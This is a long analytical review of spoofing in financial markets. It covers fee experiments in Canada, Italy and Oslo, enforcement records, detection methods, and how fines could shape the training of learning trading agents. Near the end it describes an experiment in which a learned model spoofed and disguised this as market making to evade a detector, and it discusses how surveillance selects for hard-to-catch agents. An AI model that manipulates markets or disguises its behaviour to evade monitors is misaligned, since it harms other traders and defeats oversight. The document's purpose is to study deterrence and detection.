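The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada, a predecessor of CIRO, introduced fees per message and per trade on 1 April 2012 to recover the cost of market surveillance, not to stop manipulation. It had previously charged by trading volume. In the first month, the new fees were about 0.022 Canadian cents per message and 5.5 cents per trade.

Malinova and colleagues compared March and April 2012 for 248 companies on the Toronto exchange, controlling for American stock market volatility. They focused on 94 trader accounts that sent unusually many messages, 82% of the total. These accounts sent about 30% fewer messages after the change, and the average spread widened by about 9%. The average depth of the order book rose from about $39,000 to $42,000.

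Their explanation is that market makers updated their prices less often, ran a greater risk of trading at outdated prices, and widened their spreads to compensate. Institutions paid wider spreads, although their returns on market orders improved. Small investors paid about the same spreads as before but lost more on their limit orders.

The response was surprisingly large for such a tiny fee. An account with 250,000 messages a day would have paid about $55. The rate depended on how many messages everyone else sent, and Malinova and colleagues suggest that traders reacted strongly because they could not predict what they would owe.

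The fee per trade also increased, which makes it harder to attribute the response to the message fee. The researchers estimate that the regulator previously charged about 2.2 cents for a trade of 200 shares. For an account with 5,000 such trades a day, the increase would have cost $165, three times as much as the message fee.

The study also has no comparison group of stocks without the fee. The value of trading fell by 24% between the two months, so some of the drop in messages may reflect a quieter April. Messages per trade fell by only about a fifth. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) estimates that high-frequency traders' messages fell by about 20%, a smaller drop than Malinova and colleagues found for the group they studied. The evidence for wider spreads is stronger, because Malinova and colleagues cite a separate study that found the same on a smaller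 Canadian exchange over 19 months.

### Italy's order-to-trade fee

The Italian fee explicitly targeted manipulation. The head of the securities regulator, CONSOB, told the Italian Senate that sudden cancellations could give a misleading picture of the order book and make manipulation easier. The Milan exchange introduced the fee at CONSOB's request on 2 April 2012.

Each day, the exchange divided a firm's orders by its trades across all the stocks in its main segment. The firm paid one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, rising to 2.5 cents above 1,000 per trade, up to €1,000 a day. All orders counted, regardless of their price or how long they stayed in the book.

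Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, for two months before and after the change. This is a stronger design than the Canadian one, because anything that affected all European stocks would show up in both groups. Relative to the other stocks, the Italian ones changed as follows:

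- Depth at the best prices fell by about 20%, and depth over the best five price levels by about 30%.
- The average price move around a trade, measured up to ten trades later, grew by about 45%.
- The spread did not change significantly.

Friederich and Payne found that depth also fell in the combined order books of all the exchanges that traded these stocks, so the missing orders had not simply moved to other exchanges.

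According to a CONSOB study cited by Friederich and Payne, the average ratio of orders to trades fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less. Only three of roughly 90 firms would have paid most of the fees under the old behaviour, and once behaviour changed, the exchange collected almost nothing. A maximum fee of €1,000 a day seems too small to explain such a large change. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms feared tougher measures if they did not cut back.

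Friederich and Payne do not think the missing depth consisted of false orders, because depth also fell at the best prices and spoofers usually place their orders further away. Their own estimates weaken this argument, because about 90% of the value that disappeared from the best five levels was behind the best price, where a spoofer would put it. But honest market makers also had good reason to cut those orders first, since those orders rarely trade.

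The increase in price moves after trades is better evidence. If the missing orders had been false ones, meant to be cancelled before anyone could trade with them, removing them should not have caused that increase. Much of the lost depth was therefore probably genuine, though some spoofing could have disappeared too.

*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) followed 100 Italian and 120 German stocks from 2011 to 2013 and found that the fee had no lasting effect on spreads, trading or volatility. The study did not measure depth, so it does not contradict the fall in depth, but it suggests that the fall in trading that Friederich and Payne also found was temporary.

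The American exchange DirectEdge tried a similar scheme in June 2012 and abandoned it after three months. According to Friederich and Payne, the exchange told regulators that the scheme might have discouraged useful orders, such as those placed at several price levels in less active stocks.

### Italy's tax on high-frequency orders

In March 2013, Italy added a tax of 0.02% on the value of orders generated by algorithms. It applied when a trader's cancellations and changes in one stock exceeded 60% of its new and changed orders that day. Market making was exempt.

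Because this tax depends on the value of the orders, it could exceed a spoofer's profit. The false orders in the example are worth about $40,000, so a tax on their full value would be $8, while a successful spoof gains $6. But a spoofer could avoid the tax by using one large false order instead of two. If the genuine order then trades, the spoofer has cancelled only half of its orders, which is below the 60% threshold.

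There is little evidence about how the tax worked in practice. Italy introduced it together with a much larger tax on share purchases (0.12% for trades on an exchange), and Capelle-Blancard did not separate their effects. Liquidity fell slightly in March 2013 and recovered when Italy extended the taxes to derivatives that September. The largest change was a drop in trading outside exchanges, where the tax on share purchases was higher.

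### Oslo's exemptions for useful orders

The Oslo exchange designed its fee to spare market makers. From September 2012, it charged 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each message above 70 per trade, calculated monthly. Orders that stayed in the book unchanged for more than a second did not count, and neither did changes that improved an order's price or size.

These exemptions help a market maker that moves its bid and offer up or down together. One of the two moves always improves on the previous price, so at most half of the updates count. The exemptions also help a spoofer who leaves a false order in the book for just over a second, because cancelling it then doesn't add to the count.

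Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compared stocks that had high ratios of orders to trades with stocks that did not, in May and September 2012. Changes in spreads, depth and volatility did not differ significantly between the two groups. Liquidity in Oslo also did not deteriorate relative to other exchanges that traded the same stocks.

The researchers conclude that traders responded to the fee without harming the market, but the evidence of a response is weak. Where an exchange member sent more than 50 messages per trade in a stock in May, its message-to-trade ratio was 36% lower on average in September. Where the ratio had been lower, it rose by 54% on average. Unusually high values tend to fall and unusually low ones to rise even if nothing else changes, so this pattern could have occurred without a fee. When the researchers compared groups of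 stocks, the ratio fell by about 11 more messages per trade in the affected stocks than in the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the results differ

| | Canada | Italy | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What traders paid for | Every message | Orders above 100 per trade | Messages above 70 per trade |
| Exemptions | Some for registered market makers | None for useful orders | Orders left for over a second, and improvements |
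| Order traffic | About 30% fewer messages from the most active accounts | Ratio fell to 10 or less | No significant change between groups |
| Spread | 9% wider | No significant change | No significant change |
| Depth | Slightly higher | 20–30% lower | No significant change |

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the difference to Oslo's exemptions. This is plausible, since the Canadian and Italian charges made it more expensive to update prices, and most of a market maker's messages are price updates. But if traders in Oslo changed their behaviour less, liquidity would have held up even under a badly designed fee. The study's evidence is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

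The part of liquidity that worsened also differed between Canada and Italy. A market maker can protect itself from outdated prices either by widening its spread or by offering fewer shares, and market makers in the two countries may have responded differently. It is hard to say more because the Canadian study had no comparison group.

### What the experiments reveal about spoofing

A fall in cancellations does not show that spoofing fell. Market makers account for most high-frequency orders in the Swedish data that Friederich and Payne cite, so total cancellations could have dropped sharply even if every spoofer had ignored the charges. Spoofing could also have stopped completely without visibly changing the total.

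Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that spoofers would risk exceeding Oslo's limit because they do not intend their orders to trade, but that risk depends on how they spoof. The seller in the example stays far below the limit, and a firm with plenty of honest trades could place many more false orders without exceeding it.

The Canadian and Norwegian data could have provided a more direct test, because both link orders to individual accounts or exchange members. Researchers could count how often someone placed a large order on one side of the book, traded on the other side and then cancelled the large order. If that pattern became rarer after the charge while ordinary price updates continued, it would be good evidence of deterrence. This count would measure spoofing much more closely than a count of messages does, though it would not prove intent.

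### The European limit

The European Commission explains that Article 48 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) now requires trading venues to set a maximum ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions for their members. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) sets out the details. Venues must calculate the ratio separately for each member and each financial instrument, according to A&O Shearman's *EU legislation amends technical standards for ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions*. A firm therefore cannot offset cancellations in one stock with trades in another, which Italy's 2012 fee allowed.

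The counting method still favours the spoofer. Under the FCA's *Counting methodology for orders set out for each type*, the UK regulator's copy of the EU rules, placing a limit order counts as one order, cancelling it as another, and changing it as two. The successful spoof in the example counts as five orders for one trade, while the market maker has 49. Counting shares instead narrows the gap, but the spoofer still leaves fewer shares unfilled for each share traded, 20 against the market maker's 24.

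The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has also proposed changes to a related standard on trading venues' systems. CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* describes the new requirements for circuit breakers, which halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply. Some exchanges set price limits in advance. Taiwan's futures exchange, TAIFEX (2026), applies limits of 7%, 10% and 15% in successive stages to futures and options on foreign share funds. Limits this wide would rarely interfere with a spoof like the one in the example, which raises the selling price of a $10 share by three cents, or 0.3%.

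## Spoofing and enforcement in real markets

Order records that identify individual accounts show that traders spoof in real markets, and enforcement records show that their false orders rarely trade. The most direct evidence on deterrence comes from Canada, where orders that looked like spoofing became rarer in the five days after US regulators announced manipulation cases. Fear of punishment is one of several possible explanations for the fall. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of being caught, but in three cases where both the gain and the penalty are public, that chance would have had to be at least 19%, 61% and 77% for the penalty to make spoofing unprofitable.

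### Korea changed what traders could see

*Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) uses data on every order and trade on the Korea Exchange, including the account behind each one. It identifies spoofing by fixed rules about the order and what the trader did next. The false orders sat deep in the book, where they were unlikely to trade, but they still gave the impression of a large imbalance because of the exchange's disclosure rule at the time.

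Spoofers made substantial extra profits. They placed about half of their false orders alongside day trading and preferred companies with volatile returns, low market value, low share prices and less transparent management.

When the Korean exchange changed its disclosure rule, spoofing orders fell drastically. In the grid model, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues concluded that fines deter spoofing better than uncertainty about whether it will work. The Korean change made false orders less effective without changing the penalty for being caught, yet it seems to have worked very well. Some spoofers may have switched to false orders nearer the best price, which rules designed around the old pattern could miss, so spoofing overall may have fallen by less.

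### False orders rarely trade

American enforcement records give more detail about individual spoofers. *Market manipulation in a high-frequency context* (Verhulst, 2024) analyses 204 public documents on spoofing in US futures markets from January 2010 to June 2022. The CFTC published 62 of them, and the exchange operators CME Group and ICE published 115 and 27 respectively. A few of the documents report how often the spoofer's orders traded.

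| Spoofer | False orders that traded | Genuine orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| David Skudder, soybean futures | 0.22% | 21.1% |
| David Skudder, soybean futures and options | 0.79% | 7.39% |
| Igor Oystacher, several markets | 0.83% | 54.5% |
| Krishna Mohan, share index futures | under 1% | 39% |
| Roman Banoczay Jr., crude oil futures | under 2% | 69% |

Spoofers kept these rates low mainly by cancelling quickly and staying behind other traders' orders. Sarao's program held its false orders at least three ticks from the best price. When another trader joined the queue at the same price, the program could change the size of its order by one contract, which sent the order to the back of the queue. It changed each order 161 times on average, while other traders changed theirs about once.

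Accidental fills are therefore a weak deterrent for a competent spoofer. In the example of the seller with 200 shares, the chance of an accidental fill was 2%, and an expected fine of 38 cents made the honest order as good as the spoof. If the chance were 1%, the expected fine would have to be $1.14, three times as much.

However, these spoofers may be unusually good at avoiding fills. Regulators use a low fill rate as evidence that a trader never wanted the order to trade, so they would find it harder to bring a case against someone whose false orders traded more often.

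Some spoofers also favoured overnight hours. Mohan did almost 95% of his spoofing overnight. Jiongsheng Zhao placed 98% of his orders for 50 or more contracts overnight, but only 71% of his smaller ones. In a quiet market, a smaller false order is enough to change the balance of the book, and it can stay there longer before anyone trades with it. This fits the simulations by Gu and colleagues, in which a lone spoofer earned more when liquidity was low.

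The records also support the assumption that trading programs react to false orders. A trader at Merrill Lynch Commodities told colleagues in 2010 that the algorithms were active and added, "[I]f you spoof this it really moves". Banoczay's case shows that a spoof can leave the book looking balanced. In one example, his false bids raised the buy side from 171 contracts to 291, against 290 on the sell side. A detector that flags only extreme imbalance would have missed this.

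### How often spoofing occurs on Canadian exchanges

Enforcement records cover only the spoofers whom regulators caught. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, searched for spoofing in all orders for 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. The data link each order to an anonymous trader. The researchers counted an order as a spoof if it met six conditions:

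- The trader eventually cancelled it.
- It improved on the best price on its own side of the book.
- The trader placed it within one second after a genuine order on the other side.
- It was larger than the genuine order.
- The trader cancelled it within one second after the genuine order traded or was itself cancelled.
- The trader did not trade in the direction of the false order during the second in which it was placed.

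The average stock had 128 such orders a day. In about five of these cases the genuine order traded, which Brogaard and colleagues call a successful spoof. At least half of the stock-days had no successful spoofs, while the busiest tenth had 13 or more each. The genuine orders behind the successful spoofs made up about 0.1% of trading volume.

The true number could be much higher, because the second condition excludes false orders behind the best price. Fabre and Challet say false orders are usually placed there, and Sarao's program placed them there too. The false bids in the 200-share example would not have counted either.

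However, many of the 128 attempts may have been honest. The genuine order traded in fewer than 4% of them, a lower rate than in any of the American cases above. A trader who places orders on both sides of the book and then cancels both, as market makers do when prices change, can easily meet all six conditions. Brogaard and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring market making separately. They found that market making was associated with narrower spreads, while spoofing was associated with wider gaps between trade prices and the mid-price. This suggests that the successful spoofs, at least, are not mostly market making.

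Spoofing was more common in larger companies, in heavily traded stocks and in stocks whose effective spread had been wide the day before. The effective spread is twice the distance between the price of a trade and the mid-price, so a wide spread means trading is expensive. When the researchers measured liquidity by trading volume, spoofing attempts peaked at an intermediate level of liquidity, as Williams and Skrzypacz predict. But when they used the effective spread, attempts generally kept rising as liquidity fell, contrary to the prediction.

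The preference for large companies is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found in Korea. One possible reason is that the one-second limits in the Canadian study pick out very fast traders, who may concentrate on large, busy stocks. The Korean false orders depended on a disclosure rule and did not need to be fast.

### Five days after an SEC announcement

To test deterrence, Brogaard and colleagues used 12 SEC press releases announcing charges, injunctions or judgments in stock manipulation cases. About 46% of the companies in the sample were also listed in the United States. The researchers argue that American law protects these companies' shares even when they trade on a Canadian exchange, but does not protect shares listed only in Canada. If the announcements deterred spoofers, spoofing should have fallen in the cross-listed stocks compared with the others.

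In the five days after an announcement, the number of successful spoofs in cross-listed stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to Canada-only stocks. The published standard deviation is 12.7, so this is about 2.4 fewer successful spoofs per stock per day, or roughly half the average for the whole sample. The fall was probably a smaller share of spoofing in the cross-listed stocks, because these tend to be larger companies, where spoofing was more common.

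The study compares those five days with all other days, so it doesn't show when spoofing returned to its usual level. If the effect ended after five days, the 12 announcements would have reduced spoofing on at most about a fifth of the trading days in the sample, and a regulator would need to announce a new case almost every week to keep spoofing down.

Brogaard and colleagues interpret the fall as a response to legal risk, and say it is hard to think of another way for the announcements to affect these markets. There are several:

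- **Caution among honest traders.** A firm that worries about looking like a manipulator may cancel fewer large orders. This would reduce the number of orders that meet the six conditions, even if every spoofer carried on.
- **A move to other stocks.** Spoofers who switched from cross-listed to Canada-only stocks would lower one number and raise the other. The difference between the two groups would then exaggerate the fall in total spoofing.
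- **American news.** Cross-listed stocks probably react more to events in the United States. The study controls for each stock's return, volume and illiquidity, but with only 12 announcements, a few unusual weeks could affect the result. Its standard errors allow for correlation within each stock over time, but not for a shock that hits all cross-listed stocks on the same day, so the result looks more certain than it is.

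The content of the announcements also makes deterrence less plausible. The SEC cases concerned stock manipulation in general. In one, the SEC charged four people with inflating the share prices of two very small companies. A trader who spoofs a large Canadian stock for a second at a time would learn little from these announcements about the chance of being caught.

The estimated effects on trading costs are another reason for doubt. According to the study, one standard deviation more spoofing raises the effective spread by 65%, so a fall of 0.19 standard deviations would reduce it by about 12%. Removing two or three short-lived false orders a day seems unlikely to make a stock that much cheaper to trade. Perhaps something else made cross-listed stocks more liquid in those weeks and reduced the number of orders that looked like spoofing.

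In a second test, Brogaard and colleagues examined the Dodd-Frank Act. After the Senate passed it on 20 May 2010, successful spoofs in cross-listed stocks fell by 1.26 standard deviations relative to the others, a far larger change. But the period before the vote lasted just over two weeks and included the Flash Crash of 6 May, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, so the fall may partly reflect calmer markets. In addition, the Act banned spoofing in futures, not shares, although another section strengthened the rules against manipulation by stockbrokers. Spoofing did not noticeably change when the Act became law in July.

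The announcement study gives some evidence that visible enforcement deters spoofing for a few days. It doesn't compare announcements with different penalties, so it can't show how spoofers respond to a larger fine.

### Gains and penalties

The size of past penalties is easier to judge. Suppose a trader gains G from spoofing, and if caught must give up G and pay a further penalty F. For a risk-neutral trader of the kind in Becker's theory, spoofing stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds

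G / (G + F).

The table applies this formula to the three cases, assuming the trader gives up the whole gain. The chance is for the whole course of conduct, not a single spoof.

| Case | Gain | Further penalty | Conduct | Sanction or charges | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $172.0 million | $748.2 million | 2008–2016 | 2020 | 19% |
| Sarao | $40 million | $25.7 million | 2010–2015 | Charged in 2015 | 61% |
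| Day trader in SEC settlement | $234,803 | $70,441 | From September 2020 | August 2025 | 77% |

JPMorgan's $920.2 million settlement is by far the largest. It consisted of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in compensation for losses in the market, and repayment of the $172.0 million gain. Even this would not deter a bank that expected only a 10% chance of being caught, because the penalty and compensation together would have to be nine times the gain and were only 4.3 times as large.

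The 19% is probably too low. The bank paid about eight years after the midpoint of the conduct, and if it discounted future costs by 5% a year, the necessary chance would rise to 28%. Verhulst points out that the CFTC does not publish how it calculates profits, so the gain is also uncertain. If the true gain was twice as large and the bank paid the same total, the chance would have to be 37% even without discounting.

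Sarao's penalty was the largest the CFTC imposed on an individual in Verhulst's data, but it was smaller than his reported profit. Patomak reports that the day trader whose settlement was mentioned earlier had spoofed thinly traded options on several exchanges.

Spoofers can face prison as well as fines. Michael Coscia made $1.4 million in 2011 with a program that spoofed futures markets for three months. In 2013, CME Group fined him and his company $800,000 and took back $1.3 million, and other regulators also took action. In July 2016 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, in what Arnold & Porter (2016) describe as the first successful prosecution for spoofing. Many traders would fear prison far more than the fine, so a calculation based only on money understates how strongly such cases deter people.

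Traders can also go to prison many years after the conduct. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, two former JPMorgan metals traders, were among the few accused spoofers to face a jury. CRA's *Layered Orders* (2022) reports that the jury convicted them of spoofing, wire fraud and attempted price manipulation six years after the period covered by the bank's settlement ended.

### What the totals hide

By May 2021, the CFTC and the US Justice Department had imposed more than $1.26 billion in sanctions for spoofing in futures markets, according to Vega Economics (2021). JPMorgan accounted for over 70% of this.

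Most penalties are much smaller. Of the 180 in Verhulst's data, 125 were for $100,000 or less. The average was about $3.8 million, but it drops to about $1.4 million without JPMorgan. Exchanges imposed most of the small penalties, often on individuals, some of whom probably gained little. A small fine can be adequate if the gain was small, so the size of the fines alone does not show whether they deter spoofing.

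Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law* counts 15 criminal cases against 20 people for spoofing in derivatives markets after the Dodd-Frank ban took effect, compared with 61 CFTC actions. The Justice Department charged 16 of the 20 in 2018 or later. It had prosecuted only four people for spoofing in securities markets.

Prosecutors have continued to bring securities cases since then. Bradley's *Spoofing Market Manipulation Cases Set Stage for More Enforcement* (2023) reports that in November 2023 they charged a trader at the investment bank Jefferies with 16 counts of securities and wire fraud. In June 2026, the month the SEC filed its case against Mingran Wang, Appel's *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (2026) reported on another spoofing scheme whose organiser risked prison.

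*The legal and economic implications from recent UK spoofing cases* reports that the United Kingdom has announced fewer spoofing cases than the United States. Delays in the UK can be even longer. In October 2022 the FCA published its findings against three bond futures traders for conduct in June and July 2016, more than six years earlier.

Long delays can also shift a penalty to a different company. In January 2020, the CFTC announced a $700,000 penalty against the Korean broker Mirae Asset Daewoo for spoofing between December 2014 and April 2016. The CFTC said it had reduced the penalty because the firm cooperated. WealthBriefingAsia's *South Korean brokerage pays CFTC US$700,000 for spoofing* explains that the trader had worked for Daewoo Securities, which Mirae acquired later. A penalty like this gives a buyer reason to examine a firm's past trading, but the earlier owners may have sold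 before anyone had to pay.

### How many spoofers escape?

The thresholds of 19–77% would be more useful if we knew how likely a spoofer is to be caught. The enforcement records show only that the chance per spoof is tiny. Zhao spoofed about 2,300 times between July 2012 and March 2017. If each spoof had independently had a 1% chance of ending the scheme, it would almost certainly have ended within the first few hundred. Even at 0.1%, he would have had only a 10% chance of getting through all 2,300.

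The chance of ever being caught could still be large, because the small risks from thousands of spoofs add up. At 0.1% per spoof, a trader who spoofed 2,300 times would have a 90% chance of being caught eventually, enough to deter a risk-neutral trader in all three cases in the table. But Zhao was caught, and we can't estimate the overall chance without knowing how many others spoofed as often and were not caught.

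Do and Putniņš (2023) used prosecuted cases as data for predicting manipulation. Investigators could use such a model to search for similar behaviour that regulators missed, then check what it finds. But its examples of spoofing come from people who were caught. If other spoofers escape because they behave differently, the model may miss them too, just as Byrd's detector could recognise only the kind of spoofing in its training data. We therefore cannot work out from prosecuted cases alone what share of spoofing goes undetected.

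Verhulst looked for presumed spoofs among orders placed in six agricultural futures markets from July 2019 to June 2020. She counted orders that traders placed within the best five price levels and cancelled within a second, without any trade. The orders also had to be in the top 2% of that day's new orders by how much they shifted the balance of the order book. She found nearly 250,000, including 104,200 in soybeans and 4,080 in live cattle. They made up between 0.02% and 0.17% of new orders, depending on the market.

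Her data are anonymous, and many of the orders may have been legitimate. In *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations*, Leonard, Haas and Pegden (2024) warn that patterns resembling spoofing can arise by coincidence where trading is frequent, especially when market makers are active.

These orders lasted between 0.08 and 0.25 seconds on average, too short for a person to place an order, see the reaction and cancel it. Yet of the 34 enforcement documents that describe how the spoofer placed the orders, 31 involve spoofing by hand. Either most of the very fast orders were honest, or algorithms do a large amount of spoofing that rarely leads to a case. The data do not show which explanation is right, and the answer matters for judging how well enforcement would deter a learning algorithm.

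Regulators may catch more manual spoofing because it leaves more evidence. A person who spoofs by hand may discuss it with colleagues or repeat a recognisable pattern for years. Verhulst cautions against inferring from the high share of manual cases that most spoofing is manual.

Better identification of traders would help investigators. In January 2023, Korea's regulator fined Citadel Securities 11.9 billion won ($9.6 million) over high-frequency trading in 264 stocks between October 2017 and May 2018 (Seo, 2023, *South Korea fines US brokerage $9.6 million for high-frequency trading*). The case concerned orders that an algorithm placed and cancelled, though the regulator called it market disturbance, not spoofing. The Financial Services Commission also announced that high-frequency algorithmic traders would have to register with the exchange, which would give each one its own identifier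 (*SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance*, 2023). Investigators could then follow one algorithm's orders on both sides of the book, which Verhulst could not do with anonymous data.

### Programs written to spoof

Even the known algorithmic cases are weak evidence about learning agents, because people designed the programs to spoof. Coscia's software cancelled its large orders when a set time had passed, when the small genuine orders had traded, or as soon as any large order traded. Prosecutors could use these instructions as evidence of his intent. The CFTC likewise relied on the functions Sarao had requested from a programmer, including one that cancelled an order as soon as part of it traded.

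A learned policy might produce the same orders without any such instruction. The FCA's case against the three bond futures traders is a closer guide to how a regulator might investigate such a policy, although the traders were human. Apparently no messages revealed a plan, so the FCA inferred the traders' purpose from their orders.

In the FCA's example, Diego Urra offered 90 contracts for sale. Some traded immediately, but others did not. He then placed a bid for 444 contracts two ticks below the best bid. After another trader bought the remaining contracts, Urra cancelled his bid. According to Leonard and colleagues, the episode took about 12 seconds.

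The FCA found 129 such occasions in two months. It noted that the large orders seldom traded, were often the same size, and disappeared soon after the small orders on the other side had traded. Urra also hid part of his small orders more often than he hid part of his large ones, the opposite of what one would expect from someone trying to conceal a large trade.

The traders said they were hedging clients' orders and finding out prices, and they challenged the findings before a tribunal. Leonard and colleagues criticise the FCA for describing only ten occasions without explaining how it chose them. If it picked the clearest ones, they may not represent the other 119. A fair test would also count the times the traders did not cancel a large order after a trade on the other side, and compare their pattern with that of other traders in the same market.

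The same test would work for an algorithm, since the test uses only orders and trades. A firm could run it before a regulator did, because the firm knows which program sent each order. But the test can show only that an algorithm behaves like a spoofer, not whether it learned to spoof because spoofing was profitable or was designed to do so.

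## When a fine on the firm reaches the algorithm

A fine on a trading firm affects the firm's algorithm only if someone there adds a penalty to the algorithm's reward, restricts its orders or switches it off. A firm that expects no fine has little financial reason to do any of this. It might also escape the American ban on spoofing if nobody there intended the false orders, though other rules on manipulation, supervision and market access probably close much of that gap, at least on paper.

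### Why the algorithm learns from a fine of zero

Suppose a policy π earns an average trading profit G(π) and leads to a fine F with probability p(π). The firm's expected profit is

G(π) − p(π) · F.

An algorithm rewarded only for trading profit maximises G(π). F does not appear in that objective, so a fine ten times as large would not change the optimal policy.

A trading agent cannot learn about fines from past market data. Records of orders and trades contain prices, quantities and times. The fine for a spoof appears years later in a legal document, and nobody links it to the orders that caused it. A simulated market also has no fines unless its designer adds a regulator.

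The gap matters most when some simulated traders respond to order-book imbalance, as in Byrd's market, because spoofing is then profitable in training and incurs no fine.

Adding a realistic regulator may not be enough either, because fines are rare. For the seller of 200 shares, spoofing was worth $1.90 and an honest order $1.52. If a simulated regulator fined one spoofing attempt in 1,000, at $500 a time, the expected fine would be 50 cents per attempt. That is more than the 38 cents gained by spoofing, so the honest order would be optimal. But an agent that tries spoofing 200 times in training has an 82% chance of never being fined, so it will probably learn to spoof anyway.

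An agent that does get fined overreacts. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single fine lowers the table entry for spoofing by $50, and it would take 47 average attempts without a fine to raise it back above the entry for the honest order. Charging the agent the expected fine of 50 cents on every attempt avoids both errors.

### Passing the penalty on

| What the firm does | What enters the algorithm's training | Does the size of the legal fine affect the policy? |
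|---|---|---|
| Adds an estimated penalty | A charge on orders that the developer classes as false | Yes, if the developer's estimate follows it |
| Uses a detector | A charge that depends on the detector's score | Only if the developer scales the charge to the fine |
| Restricts the agent's actions | A limit on suspicious orders | No |
| Withdraws the agent after a fine | Nothing | No |

In every row, the legal fine still affects whether the firm bothers to act.

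**An estimated penalty.** The developer subtracts an estimate of the expected fine from the reward whenever the agent completes a suspicious sequence. In the example, this charge has to exceed 38 cents to deter spoofing. If the true expected fine is 50 cents, a developer who underestimates it by more than 24% trains an agent that spoofs as readily as if there were no charge. Raising the charge from 10 cents to 30 would also change nothing. In a model with many states, the response is more gradual because spoofing becomes unprofitable in some states before others. The developer must also assign a monetary value to consequences such as prison, which fall on people rather than the program.

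Byrd's detector supplied a penalty without requiring an estimate of the legal fine, but detectors also flag some honest orders by mistake. If a detector flags 90% of spoofs and 3% of honest orders, a charge of 44 cents per flag is enough to make honest trading the better choice, and it costs the honest trader about a cent per order. If it flags 50% of spoofs and 30% of honest orders, the charge has to exceed $1.90, and an honest order loses more than a third of its value.

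A detector can also learn alongside the agent. *The Agentic Regulator* describes an earlier experiment in which a model that generates orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as market making. The researchers added a second network to detect the spoofing, and the first model eventually had to become an honest market maker to escape detection. A detector that learns is more promising than a fixed one, but a low score from it still would not prove that the market maker was honest.

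**A restriction on actions.** The developer can instead have the algorithm maximise G(π) subject to

C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected number of suspicious sequences per day and d is the limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve it is to charge λ for each suspicious sequence and raise λ until the policy stays within the limit. In the example, with a limit of zero, λ would rise to just over 38 cents. It works like a fine, but the training procedure finds its size, so nobody has to estimate the legal one.

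With a limit of five, however, the agent has reason to spoof five times a day, when spoofing is most profitable. A block avoids this. For example, the firm's software could reject any large order while the agent has a small one waiting on the other side of the book. This would also stop some honest market making, and the agent might find a spoof that the rule does not cover.

A firm that switches off an agent after a fine doesn't have to forecast the fine, but the agent learns nothing from being switched off. If the firm trains a replacement with the same reward in the same simulated market, the replacement will probably spoof too.

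Withdrawal can also select for agents that are hard to catch. Suppose a firm runs 40 spoofing agents that its surveillance has a 50% chance of catching each year, and ten that it has a 5% chance of catching. After three years, about five of the easily caught agents and nine of the others remain. The share of spoofers that are hard to catch has risen from a fifth to nearly two-thirds, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

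*The Agentic Regulator* proposes to connect these controls to regulators. Besides the detectors inside each firm, regulators would run programs that look for patterns in anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the results. Regulators could also send out new limits that every firm's controls would have to apply, so a change in the law would affect an algorithm's training more directly. However, the proposal's spoofing case study combines results from earlier experiments and does not test the full system.

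A firm that includes the fine in its trading agent's reward takes a legal risk, because the code would show that someone foresaw spoofing and chose how heavily to discourage it. If the penalty turned out to be too low to prevent spoofing, a prosecutor could use the code as evidence that the firm knew what its agent might do. A firm that never considered spoofing would leave no such evidence. Where liability depends on intent, the law may therefore discourage firms from building the fine into the reward, which is the step that would make it effective.

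### Whose intent counts?

The Dodd-Frank Act bans spoofing and two other practices in the same section, and the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) interprets each ban as requiring a different state of mind.

| Prohibited conduct | State of mind the CFTC must prove |
|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid | None |
| Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period | At least recklessness |
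| Spoofing | Intent to cancel before execution |

The CFTC uses an established definition of recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm could meet this definition if it lets a profit-maximising agent place large orders and cancel them cheaply, and never checks whether the agent spoofs, but recklessness would not be enough to violate the spoofing ban.

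Intent is easiest to prove when a person wrote the instruction to cancel, as in Coscia's case. It is harder to prove when a firm discovers that its agent's large orders almost never trade and leaves the agent running. The firm then knows that the agent will cancel most of these orders, but an honest market maker also knows that it will cancel most of its own orders. The CFTC considers the market context, the pattern of trading and how often the orders fill, so a decision to keep running the agent could support an inference of intent. If nobody at the firm checked how often the orders traded, there may be no human intent to prove.

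Barr and colleagues, whose learning algorithm manipulated a benchmark, raise this worry in the title of another paper, *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) makes the argument more fully. As Azzutti and Stiehl summarise it, a self-learning trading agent could discover old and new forms of market abuse without human instruction. If its developers can neither predict nor fully explain its behaviour, liability that depends on intent and causation may stop working. They acknowledged that most trading systems in 2021 still combined human and machine decisions.

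For spoofing, intent is the more serious of the two problems. The orders come from the firm's account, so there is little doubt about who sent them, and the CFTC does not have to prove that they moved the price. Even if nobody can explain the network that chose the orders, investigators can work from the orders alone, as the FCA did with the bond futures traders.

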